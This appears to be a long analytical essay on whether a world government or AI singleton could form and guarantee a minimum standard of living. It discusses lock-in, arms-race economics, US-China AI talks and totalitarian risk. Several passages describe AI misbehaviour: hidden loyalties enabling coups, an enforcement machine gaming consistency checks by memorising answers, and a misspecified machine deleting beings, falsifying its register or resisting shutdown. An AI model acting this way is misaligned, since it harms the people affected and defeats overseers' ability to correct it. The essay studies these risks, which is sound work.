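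Yudkowsky was tentative about the idea even in 2001. He called the "illegal operation" picture incredibly anthropomorphic and said it sounded like a child's fantasy. He thought the choice belonged to the AI, which should become a Sysop only if it predicted good results. If no single entity could be trusted with power, he thought the AI should keep civilisations independent.

He later told readers to treat everything he had written up to 2001 as the work of a different person whose opinions he didn't share. In *Free to Optimize*, he suggested that one way to help people might be to give them a world with better rules, stable and understandable enough for them to improve their own futures together. Such rules would be more like laws of nature than an official who intervenes.

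*The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a critical blog post, says that Yudkowsky has gone from wanting one machine in charge of everything to wanting to stop AI altogether, and that both views show the same absolutism. The two views are compatible, though, because someone can think that a benevolent Sysop would be good and also that nobody yet knows how to build one safely.

### A breach a thousand light years away

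Even a perfect Sysop can't act faster than light. If a colony 1,000 light years away starts depriving its uploads of the minimum, the news takes 1,000 years to reach the capital and the response takes at least another 1,000. The last column of the table gives the wait as experienced by minds running a thousand times faster than humans.

| Distance from the capital | Earliest response | Subjective wait for fast minds |
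|---|---|---|
| 4.4 light years (Alpha Centauri) | 9 years | 9,000 years |
| 1,000 light years | 2,000 years | 2 million years |
| 100,000 light years (across the Milky Way) | 200,000 years | 200 million years |
| 2.5 million light years (the Andromeda galaxy) | 5 million years | 5 billion years |

A population that doubles every year can use up a star's entire output within decades, so a response after 2,000 years is far too late. The criminals could also flee. If they left that colony on the day of the crime, heading directly away from the capital at 99% of the speed of light, even pursuers who could set off at light speed the moment the news arrived would not catch them until 200,000 years after the crime, and pursuers slower than the criminals would never catch them.

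Local police could respond much sooner. If every colony were within ten light years of a police station, help could arrive in a little over 20 years. But the police might set up a rival power, and the capital would be too far away to stop them. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company that grabbed unclaimed resources within the solar system could gain a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and outgrow everyone else without fighting. Police stationed next to an unclaimed star would have a similar opportunity.

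Distance is also central to the philosopher Émile Torres's case against colonising space. In *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* (2018), published under the name Phil Torres, Torres concludes that colonisation could make human annihilation more likely. The argument draws on Thomas Hobbes, who thought people need a sovereign, the "Leviathan", to stop them from attacking one another out of fear. Colonists would evolve into different species with different cultures and weapons. No Leviathan could police them across the distances between them, so each might strike first in case another did. In a related article, which the philosopher John Danaher discusses in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres calls every second of delay in colonising space "immensely desirable".

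The political scientist Daniel Deudney also wants humanity to put off large-scale colonisation. In his book *Dark Skies* (2020), he warns that anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, where he calls this Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". He objects that Torres doesn't properly consider how minds might evolve once they are no longer biological. He also thinks arguments against diversity in space come dangerously close to arguments against diversity in general, and could encourage totalitarianism.

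Torres's argument works well against a singleton that relies on sending police. It is much weaker if the colonists already want to obey the law, but designing them to want this would limit the diversity that Ćirković values.

### Colonists who want to obey

In a footnote to *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom proposes that the singleton send out only colonisers that fundamentally desire to obey its basic laws. One law would require them to ensure that their offspring share this desire. The laws would also require stricter checks on offspring as technology improves, so that the chance of defection tends to zero. Bostrom accepts that this seems daunting but considers it a technical problem, and any galactic empire would have extremely advanced technology.

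The checks have to keep improving because any constant chance of failure eventually produces a defector. If each copy independently has a chance *p* of not wanting to obey, the chance that all *n* copies are loyal is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In the table, *p* is one in a trillion.

| Number of copies | Chance that all are loyal | Expected number of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| A billion | 99.9% | 0.001 |
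| A trillion | 37% | 1 |
| Ten trillion | 0.005% | 10 |
| 2 × 10<sup>21</sup>, one for each star within reach | Practically zero | 2 billion |

A single defector may be enough to ruin the plan, because it can copy itself without any checks.

The chance of failure per copy also has to fall fast enough. Suppose the number of new copies doubles every generation. If the chance of failure per copy halves each time, the expected number of defectors stays the same, and one will appear sooner or later. If the chance falls to a quarter each time, the expected number of defectors halves, so the total across all generations is at most twice the number expected in the first. If the number expected in the first generation were one in a million, the risk of ever having a defector would be at most two in a million.

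Error correction can achieve this for random errors. Suppose a coloniser stores the basic law in several places, each bit has a one in a thousand chance of flipping between checks, and every check restores the majority version. With three copies, a bit goes wrong only if at least two flip, and the chance of that is about three in a million. With five copies the chance is about one in 100 million, and with 21 it is less than one in 10<sup>27</sup>. A little extra storage therefore makes up for an enormous increase in the number of colonisers.

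Changes that come from learning or new abilities need a different safeguard, and Bostrom suggests "safety pacts". Before an upload changes itself, it gives agents it trusts, or a copy of itself, the power to reverse the change if they think its earlier self wouldn't have approved. A colony could use a similar pact to protect its commitment to the minimum standard of living.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but they might not be. If every coloniser uses the same checking software, they all share its flaws, and one clever argument against the law might persuade them all.

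Bostrom adds that a singleton could postpone wide-ranging colonisation until it had the technology to keep itself stable. The delay would put very little of the universe out of reach. The farthest anyone could travel is 16.6 billion light years, and this limit falls by about one light year every year, so the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion a year. Over 10,000 years, less than two millionths of that volume would be lost, and the Sun would use up about the same fraction of its remaining lifetime.

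### Keeping the law unchanged for a million years

The law could also change at the centre, as new leaders reinterpret or abandon it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI could prevent this. It could preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly, and AGI-based institutions would probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

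Storing the text of a law is easier than interpreting it, since the error correction that protects a coloniser's copy would also protect the original. A law that guarantees every person enough to live on doesn't settle whether a new kind of mind is a person, and later judges might answer according to their own values. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill compares institutions based on AGI to summoning the framers of the American constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret it. A singleton could similarly store a machine that understands what the law's founders intended, and wake it for difficult cases. The machine's values wouldn't have changed in storage, but it would know nothing about how the world had changed since. Somebody would have to explain the case to it, and a dishonest explanation could decide the outcome.

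Karnofsky describes virtual environments that would prohibit certain changes, or reset to an earlier state if one was about to happen. He finds it disturbing that a dictator could use this to stay in power forever, but it could also permanently protect human rights. To enforce a minimum standard of living, the environment might reset if anyone's income fell below the floor. Resetting the inhabitants would be a terrible remedy, because it would erase everything they had experienced since the last save.

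Resetting the machines that enforce the floor is less objectionable. Every year, the singleton could give them the same 10,000 old cases to decide, and use a trusted copy to restore any machine whose answers had changed. But a machine that no longer aimed to enforce the floor could still pass this test by memorising the old answers.

Karnofsky points out that digital people need not age, so founders who became digital could in principle enforce the minimum themselves for as long as their computers kept running. But Hanson told io9 that minds tend to become fragile over time, which may limit an upload's useful career to several centuries of subjective time. If each career lasted 300 years, a million years of rule would take over 3,300 careers. The singleton could start each leader from the same saved copy, but none would remember earlier reigns.

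These safeguards can start out lasting much less than a million years. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for how short periods of entrenchment can lead to longer ones. Suppose a world government protects the floor for ten years with a 10% risk of failure, and uses that time to build safeguards that last 100 years with a 1% risk. It then uses those 100 years to build safeguards that last 1,000 years with a 0.1% risk, and so on. The floor would have about an 89% chance of lasting 11 million years. With a constant risk of 1% per century, its chance of lasting even 100,000 years would be about 0.004%.

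No institution has ever done anything like this, and even the people who take the idea seriously have doubts. Karnofsky calls his account of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill considers institutions enforced by AGI fairly likely within our lifetimes, but says he isn't confident. In *What is lock-in?*, Riedel defines values as locked in if a singleton run by AGI has them and they don't change over time. This definition leaves open whether anyone could build a singleton whose values stay the same.

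A perfectly stable law would also preserve its founders' mistakes. If they wrongly decided that some kind of mind felt nothing, minds of that kind would go without the minimum for as long as the law lasted. The singleton could reduce this danger by allowing later generations to add new kinds of being to the law but never to remove any. But someone might then add a trillion simple devices that feel nothing, leaving too little for everyone else.

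## Whether a singleton will come to exist

No singleton has existed so far. In 2005 Bostrom judged the singleton hypothesis, that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form one, to be "more likely true than not", but he gave no exact probability and no date. "Eventually" could mean this century or a million years from now, and everyone who lived before then would go without the guarantee. His definition also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because a singleton need not be a world government.

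### Bostrom's reasons

Bostrom gave several reasons to think a singleton will come to exist. People have organised themselves on an ever larger scale, from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states, nation states and now regional alliances. If this trend continues, it ends with one organisation at the top. New technologies, especially surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI, could make central control easier. An agency that gained a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could also use it to stop others from catching up.

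People may also come to want a singleton as arms races and similar problems get worse, and a catastrophe could speed this up. Bostrom's examples are the League of Nations and the United Nations, which both grew out of world wars. They also show that even a catastrophe may do little to bring about a singleton. The Second World War was the deadliest in history and ended with the first use of nuclear weapons, but the United Nations gave five countries a veto over its Security Council. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

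Bostrom named two forces that could prevent a singleton. One is cryptography, which could make strong central control harder as more of life moves onto computers. A government that can't read messages or trace payments will struggle to detect a conspiracy or collect a tax. The other is "enlightened resistance" from people who conclude that the drawbacks of creating a singleton would outweigh the benefits.

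### The number of states

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), contrasts this with about 200 today and sees a clear trend. On average, the number has halved every 260 years. At that rate, it would take almost 2,000 more years to reach a single community. Nobody can reliably count the communities of 1000 BC, but if there were only 60,000, the same calculation gives about 2,800 years.

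The number of states has risen since 1945. The United Nations began with 51 members and has had 193 since 2011. Some of the new members, such as Japan, were old states that joined late, but most had been part of the European empires or the Soviet Union.

The number of states is a poor measure of how power is distributed. A world of 200 states in which two hold most of the power may be closer to a singleton than a world of 50 equally powerful states. Most of the new states are also small, so their arrival spread power less than one would expect from their number.

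Assadi finds a similar trend in the history of life, from single cells to multicellular animals and then to ant colonies and wolf packs. But he notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and no organism has included all of life, except perhaps at life's very beginning. He also points out that for most of history nobody had the technology to run a world government, so its absence until now is weak evidence about the future.

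Even if a world government forms, it might not last. Assadi notes that a government that lasted a million years would exist for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth has left. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, that fraction is a tenth of one percent.

A world state could also arise from an unexpected source. Assadi imagines a person in the year 600 who wonders whether one state will ever control the whole Middle East and North Africa. That person would have studied the Persian and Byzantine empires and failed to foresee the rise of Islam.

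### Nuclear weapons

Hobbes thought individuals need a sovereign because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, but that states could manage without one because they are much harder to kill. Nuclear weapons changed this, and some international relations scholars, known as nuclear one-worlders, concluded that states would now have to submit to a common power too. Jebari and Adler report in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025) that in 1947 James Burnham predicted either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Neither has happened in the 79 years since.

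Wendt gives two reasons why nuclear weapons might not be enough to make states unite under a common power. The philosopher Gregory Kavka pointed out that someone who murders a neighbour may well survive, but a state that attacks a nuclear power should expect to be destroyed. States that aren't suicidal can therefore deter one another, and may prefer a tense stand-off to giving up their independence, as they did in the Cold War. The second reason is that disarming requires trust. All states might be safer under a common power, but the first to disarm would be vulnerable to the others.

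Deudney accepts that nuclear weapons make the present system of independent states dangerous, but he doesn't think a world state is the best remedy. According to Jebari and Adler, he favours a federal institution in which several separate authorities must agree before anyone can use the weapons. States would depend on the institution for their security, but nobody would hold all the power. Deudney thinks such a system would be stable, at least while all geopolitical powers are on Earth.

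### Wendt's struggle for recognition

Wendt thinks fear alone won't produce a world state, and adds a second motive, the desire for recognition. People want others to accept that they have rights and are owed reasons for any violation of those rights. They want this as individuals and as members of groups, and will sometimes risk their lives for it. He describes five stages in the formation of a world state, each of which fixes a weakness in the one before.

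1. In a system of states, every state treats the others as enemies with no rights. The strong conquer the weak, and equals wear each other out until they agree to recognise one another.
2. In a society of states, governments respect each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars. As weapons improve, these wars kill more people, who put pressure on their leaders to stop.
3. In a world society, states settle disputes peacefully, but none has to help the victim of a rogue state.
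4. Under collective security, all members defend each other, but any of them can leave and rearm.
5. A world state makes recognition enforceable and can stop members from seceding.

States may skip stages or slip back, but Wendt expects every setback to be temporary. A conqueror who skipped straight to a world empire would have to recognise the empire's subjects as equals, or they would eventually break away.

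Great powers are the main obstacle to a world state, because they can already protect themselves. Wendt thinks they will change their minds as dangerous weapons spread to smaller states and terrorist groups, and as small states join together to balance them. He guesses that a world state will emerge within "100–200(?) years", though he says his argument doesn't depend on the date. In an earlier draft of *Why a World State is Inevitable*, he guessed 100.

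Wendt's claim of inevitability is very strong. He compares the process to a puppy's growth into a dog, which happens without the puppy trying. People know that puppies become dogs because they have watched many grow up, but there is only one world system, and nobody has seen how it ends. Wendt admits that this makes his claim hard to test. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replies that very little except death is beyond the power of human free will and social construction.

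Wendt's treatment of nationalism makes his theory even harder to test. He says that in 1945 most people lived in empires that didn't recognise them as full subjects, so they had to win their own states before they could freely join a larger one. That may be true, but if mergers and break-ups of states both count in favour of the theory, the rise from 51 UN members to 193 can't count against it.

Wendt's claim that an unequal empire must fall also depends on its subjects being able to revolt. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and mind control could let a singleton prevent internal challenges forever. This objection would defeat Wendt's reason for expecting the final state to respect everybody, but not the singleton hypothesis, since a tyranny can be a singleton.

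### Whether a "world system of governance" would be a singleton

Jebari and Adler combine these arguments with the liberal theory that trade, international institutions and democracy reinforce one another until war becomes unthinkable. They predict a "world system of governance" that would greatly reduce the risk of war, settle disputes with authority its members accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. They leave open whether it would be a world state, a union or something like Deudney's federation.

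They expect a singleton within a few centuries, if one emerges at all. Part of their evidence is that world trade grew from about 25% of world output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022. This is a weak basis for a forecast about government, because trade had also reached a record share of world output before 1914 and didn't prevent the First World War.

Jebari and Adler also answer John Mearsheimer, who thinks oceans make it too hard for any state to dominate the world. The British Empire came closest, but it couldn't control major powers far from Europe. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites, long-range drones and cyber attacks have made distance matter less. Mearsheimer also objects that international institutions are tools of powerful states and can't restrain them. Jebari and Adler leave this objection to liberal theorists, although it is more damaging than the first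 to the view that institutions will gradually grow into a world government.

One reply to the worry that the system might collapse after a few centuries is that Wendt, Deudney and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama each consider their own version stable. But these are three different systems, so the agreement is weaker evidence of stability than it seems.

Most of these systems would lack the two powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

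| System | Could it put down every threat? | Would it control taxes and territory? |
|---|---|---|
| Deudney's shared control of nuclear weapons | No, it mainly stops any one authority from using them alone | No |
| A worldwide union like the European Union | No, members could leave, as Britain did in 2020 | Very little; the EU's budget is about 1% of its members' income |
| Wendt's world state | Yes, including attempts to secede | It could, though he would allow members to run their own economies |

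Jebari and Adler are interested in preventing human extinction, and a peaceful union may do that as well as a state. Guaranteeing a minimum standard of living requires more, because a union that can't stop its members from leaving also can't stop them from copying minds without limit. Jebari and Adler's prediction could therefore come true without producing a singleton.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

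A singleton could also form without anyone else's consent if a country or company gained a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The lead could be military or come from economic growth.

Assadi's example is the Industrial Revolution, which took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. He suggests that a similar acceleration could take the United States or China from about 15% to, say, 95%. That would be a much larger gain than Britain's, whose output rose about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world's, from 1/99 to 15/85. The same 17-fold gain would take a country from 15% of world output to about 76%. A country could also pull ahead at ordinary growth rates if its rivals stagnated. After 200 years of 2% annual growth, it would be 52 times as rich as a rival that started level and did not grow.

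Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how AI might do this. If all countries grow at the same constant rate, their shares never change. But once machines can do all work, output can pay for more machines, which produce more output, so growth itself may speed up. Most economists don't expect so dramatic a change, as Forethought acknowledges. Its simple model is

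*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* × *Y*, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Suppose a leader starts with 60 units of output, the rest of the world has 40, and *k* is 0.001.

| Year | Leader | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
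| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula reaches infinity shortly afterwards, so physical limits would have to stop the growth at some point, but the leader only needs the growth to last long enough.

This works only for a leader that starts with more than half of world output. If it has less, the others can trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, but it and its allies together have more than half. Forethought estimates that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold, about half the rise in Assadi's figures. It also estimates that a similar gain from AI would raise the United States' share to about 70%.

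The leader would also have to do without some foreign goods. No country can make advanced computer chips alone, and cutting off trade might reduce everyone's output by two thirds for a while. Forethought thinks a leader might accept this loss if it expected to recover within months, or that it might separate from the others gradually instead.

Forethought is most worried about copying. Countries that are behind can adopt inventions that the leader had to pay for, which is how Japan and China caught up quickly. American AI companies would also want to sell their systems to German factories, which would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the leader would have to block many sales that would make it richer. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from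 spreading. The most likely version is a group of American allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries. It could also happen after a coup by a small group that wanted power for its own sake.

One reader commented on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that spying and copying happen at a human pace. If the leader's progress became 100 times faster and its rivals still took seven months to copy each invention, they would be behind by what used to be 58 years of progress. But rivals could also use AI to spy and copy, which might shorten the delay.

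*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, models a leader and a follower under a wide range of assumptions. In some runs, the follower catches up because it can copy the leader and because new capital is hard to build quickly. In others, even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance. This can happen without self-improving AI, for example if a company's customers generate data that improve its product, or if its profits pay for data centres that nobody else can afford. The follower does much better if it acts while the gap is small. The model doesn't establish which outcome to expect.

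A single company would find it harder. In Forethought's example, a company has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world owns $400 trillion. If the company's factories could double themselves every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought expects doubling to take about a year soon after AGI arrives. At that rate the company would need almost nine years to overtake the rest of the world, which gives governments plenty of time to intervene. Forethought still finds it "surprisingly plausible" that a company could do this, and later added that faster doubling now seemed more likely.

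Even a power with 95% of world output might not be able to form a singleton. Assadi points out that a coalition with the other 5% could still have great influence if it had nuclear weapons. This nuclear check would disappear if one power learned to block nuclear missiles and the others didn't.

A country that can dominate the world may also choose not to. From 1945 to 1949 the United States had the only nuclear weapons, and it didn't try to conquer everyone else. AI might remove this safeguard as well, because the system that gains the advantage could act against its creators' wishes.

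### How close the AI race is

No one has such a lead today. Epoch AI ranks language models on an index that combines many tests. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and a typical model had held it for about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts models rather than companies, so a company that overtakes its own model adds to the total.

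Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Copying also seems to be fast. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. This supports Forethought's view that technology is hard to contain. But a country can match its rival's models and still have far fewer computers to run them on, as RAND's author points out in a summary also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. A short lead could also matter much more if AI began to speed up its own development.

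The two leading countries, the United States and China, agreed in September 2026 to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry confirmed the talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had been established and that he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release.

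The planned US-China AI incident channel is a long way from a common authority. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two countries to warn each other about accidents, such as an AI shutting down a hospital, but not to agree on comprehensive rules. One of them, Chris McGuire, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but remained rivals for the rest of the Cold War.

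### Putting numbers on it

Assadi offers a way to calculate how likely competition is to decide the future. If it does so whenever world government, strong coordination and strong defences are all missing, then

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi doesn't recommend particular numbers, and the ones in this table are invented. They are based on a 50% chance of a world government, a 40% chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 30% chance of strong defences if there is neither.

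| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| World government | 50% | 50% |
| Strong coordination without a world government | 50% × 40% | 20% |
| Strong defences only | 50% × 60% × 30% | 9% |
| None of the three | 50% × 60% × 70% | 21% |

On these numbers, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21%. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist but fail to control competition, or collapse after a few centuries. Assadi would reduce the result to allow for extinction or a takeover by uncontrolled AI. If the combined chance of these is 20%, the 21% falls to about 17%. An AI takeover could still produce a singleton, though not one that humans chose.

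The later probabilities must account for the earlier failures. A world that couldn't form a government may have powers that distrust each other too much to coordinate. If the chance of strong coordination in such a world is only 10%, the bound rises from 21% to about 32%.

To get the bound below 1% with three equal probabilities, each safeguard would need at least a 78% chance of appearing when the others had failed. Assadi argues that anyone who dismisses an evolutionary future must be this confident about something.

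When a singleton forms also matters, because humanity has to survive until then. Jebari and Adler cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century is one in six. If that risk stayed the same every century, humanity would have a 69% chance of lasting the 200 years in Wendt's guess, but less than a 3% chance of lasting the 2,000 years it would take to reach a single state on Carneiro's trend.

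## Whether a singleton would be benevolent

Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers its powers but not its goals, so a singleton could last for a million years without helping anyone. Even a neutral one would break the guarantee, because the guarantee requires actively helping people who are starving.

### What neighbours do for a bad state

Bostrom accepts that states can turn bad too. But a bad singleton would lack the neighbours that may outgrow a bad state, invade it, take in people who flee it, pass on their inventions or show its inhabitants that life could be better.

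Neighbouring countries have made a great difference in the past. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, and their rule ended when Vietnam invaded. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall to keep the rest in. Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore in 1978, shortly before he began to open up China's economy.

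The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* stresses that people harmed by a world government's policies couldn't "vote with their feet" by emigrating, because every country would have the same government. It also predicts that a world government would worsen voter ignorance, because one voter among five billion has almost no chance of deciding an election and so has little reason to study the issues.

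Even a well-meaning singleton would be at a disadvantage without other countries. If it paid for the minimum standard of living in a way that slowly ruined the economy, it would have no richer country to learn from.

However, competition between states mainly corrects failings that make a state weaker. The Atlantic slave trade made money for European powers, and more than three centuries of fierce competition between them did not end it. Britain banned its own trade in 1807, after its ships had carried some three million people into slavery. As the world's dominant naval power, it then acted against other countries' slavers and freed roughly 150,000 captives over the next sixty years.

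Nearly every rich country has factory farming, and none has fallen behind its rivals as a result. A world of many states does little to protect beings who have no power and can't leave, such as farm animals or uploaded minds running on somebody else's hardware. These beings would therefore lose less than most humans if a singleton replaced those states.

### Seizing power

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government could easily become totalitarian. On Econlib (2008), he quotes his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", where he warns that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could be used to justify uniting the world, and that unification may be the greater danger. He adds that countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century often became rich, while those that waged "total war" on it often starved.

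That warning matters for anyone who wants a singleton to abolish poverty, since Stalin and Mao both promised plenty and caused famines. But Caplan's comparison leaves out countries such as Sweden and Germany, which taxed heavily to help the poor and stayed rich and free. The danger comes more from rulers nobody can remove than from the aim of ending poverty.

If a world government already existed, a dictator might not need to conquer the world to rule it. 80,000 Hours points out that totalitarians have taken over democratic countries from within and could do the same to a global institution. But it also thinks such institutions may need strong powers to manage catastrophic risks, and says it doesn't know how to weigh the two dangers against each other.

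Readers debated whether a world government would be safe under an earlier post by Caplan on Econlib (2005). One thought a planned world federation would be fairly safe, because a would-be dictator would have no foreign enemy to justify emergency powers and no army to take over. Another replied that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. A ruler could also justify emergency powers by citing enemies at home. A singleton that limits copying could always find some, since it could accuse almost anyone of hiding unlicensed minds.

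Until now, people who seized power have needed a lot of help. In August 1991, hardliners attempting a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal to him personally. A developer could give its systems a secret loyalty that would go unnoticed until the army and the government depended on them. Or a handful of people could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking. They recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole use of the most powerful systems.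 These measures have to be in place before anyone attempts a coup.

This kind of coup would be especially bad for a guaranteed minimum. A ruler has to feed the millions of workers and soldiers he depends on, whatever he thinks of them, unless machines can replace them.

### Succession and permanent dictatorship

Caplan writes on Econlib that the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones didn't last long. Hitler lost a war after less than thirteen years in power. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. It matters a great deal whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

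Caplan's answer depends on succession, because a regime lasts only if each new leader believes in it as firmly as the last. Shutting future leaders off from foreign ideas would be safest, but a country that does this falls behind its rivals. If it lets them study what other countries do, some of them stop believing in the regime. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this dilemma. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession the great technological danger.

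North Korea is a partial exception. The Kim family has ruled it since 1948 and has passed power from father to son twice. It has fallen very far behind South Korea, as Caplan's argument predicts, but it hasn't yet collapsed.

80,000 Hours describes how AI might solve a dictatorship's succession problem. AI might help invent treatments that keep the dictator alive, or he could put it in charge of the army and police with orders to pursue his goals after his death. Error correction could then preserve those goals just as effectively as it could preserve a guaranteed minimum standard of living.

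Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours' rough estimate for about the next century is less than 1%. The two are consistent if Caplan's 5% is spread evenly over ten centuries, which gives about 0.5% per century. Both figures are guesses, and Caplan adds that anybody who loses sleep over his chapter is taking him too seriously.

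If a singleton formed, the chance that it would be totalitarian and last must be higher than Caplan's 5%, because his figure also allows for the possibility that no world government ever emerges. If he thought a world government had a 50% chance of emerging in that period, his figure would imply a one in ten chance that it would be totalitarian and last. If he thought it had only a 10% chance of emerging, the implied chance would be one in two.

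### Whether intelligence brings kindness

A superintelligent machine wouldn't need to keep generals loyal or fear old age, as a human ruler might. But Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that nobody should count on it being wise enough to be kind, though some people hope it would be. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

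Chess programs show how the same skill can serve opposite goals. A typical program searches through possible moves and scores each resulting position. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the same search becomes equally good at finding the quickest way to lose.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as mathematical ideals that nobody could build and as physically possible machines. Showing that such agents are possible doesn't show that the machines people build are likely to have strange goals, since their makers will be trying to give them sensible ones.

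Bostrom's second thesis explains why strange goals would be dangerous. Agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same means, such as more resources and their own survival. Even without hostility toward anyone, a singleton that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would have a use for all the energy that a minimum standard of living requires.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the opposing view to the tradition of Immanuel Kant, in which a more rational being would better understand what is moral and be better able to act on it. If that is right, a superintelligent singleton would work out that every conscious being matters and treat them accordingly.

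There is some evidence that more capable AI systems understand morality better. *Safetywashing* (2024) found a correlation of about 0.8 between the general capability of language models of the time and their scores on a test of moral knowledge. But the paper separates knowing what is right from being inclined to do it. Its list of "dubious intuitive arguments" includes the argument that smarter machines should be more moral because more intelligent people tend to be more cooperative. Sociopaths can be intelligent and know what other people consider wrong without being inclined to avoid it.

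Cooperation is useful for nearly any goal when an agent is surrounded by others who can help or hurt it, but this is a weak reason to expect a singleton to be kind. By definition, nobody can threaten a singleton, and a superintelligent one might gain almost nothing from the work of weaker minds. It may therefore have little self-interested reason to cooperate with its subjects, even though they would depend on it.

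*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the orthogonality thesis. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. On this account, intelligence comes with values built in, and a superintelligence that turned the Earth into paperclips is "highly unrealistic". This is a reasonable objection to the idea that engineers simply add goals to a finished intellect. But the values that evolution built into humans are compatible with slavery and factory farming, so a singleton with similar values could still leave most beings without a minimum standard of living.

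### Goals that are nearly right

Suppose the designers do try to make a machine care about the minimum standard of living, and tell it to reduce the number of beings below the floor using as few resources as possible. A million beings are below it. Raising each one above the floor takes ten units of resources, while painlessly deleting each one takes one. The machine deletes them all, because that reduces the number to zero with a tenth of the resources.

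If the designers forbid killing, the machine might instead change its register of beings so that poor ones no longer count, or alter their minds so that they need less. People can easily correct each of these mistakes if they notice it in time and can switch the machine off, but a singleton able to suppress every threat might treat an attempt to switch it off as one.

The researcher Brian Tomasik has argued that a machine with nearly the right goals could cause more suffering than one with completely alien goals. A singleton whose only goal is to compute digits of pi would probably leave nobody alive to suffer. One whose goal is to fill the universe with conscious beings, but which is slightly wrong about what is good for them, could keep trillions of them alive in misery. A guarantee could therefore fail by misjudging what is good for beings as well as by leaving some of them out.

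### Kind to some

A more ordinary failure is a well-meaning regime that looks after only some of those who need it. The 1935 law that introduced old-age pensions in the United States left out farm workers and domestic servants. About two thirds of Black workers held such jobs. Congress brought most of the excluded workers into the system in the 1950s, under pressure from people who could vote and organise.

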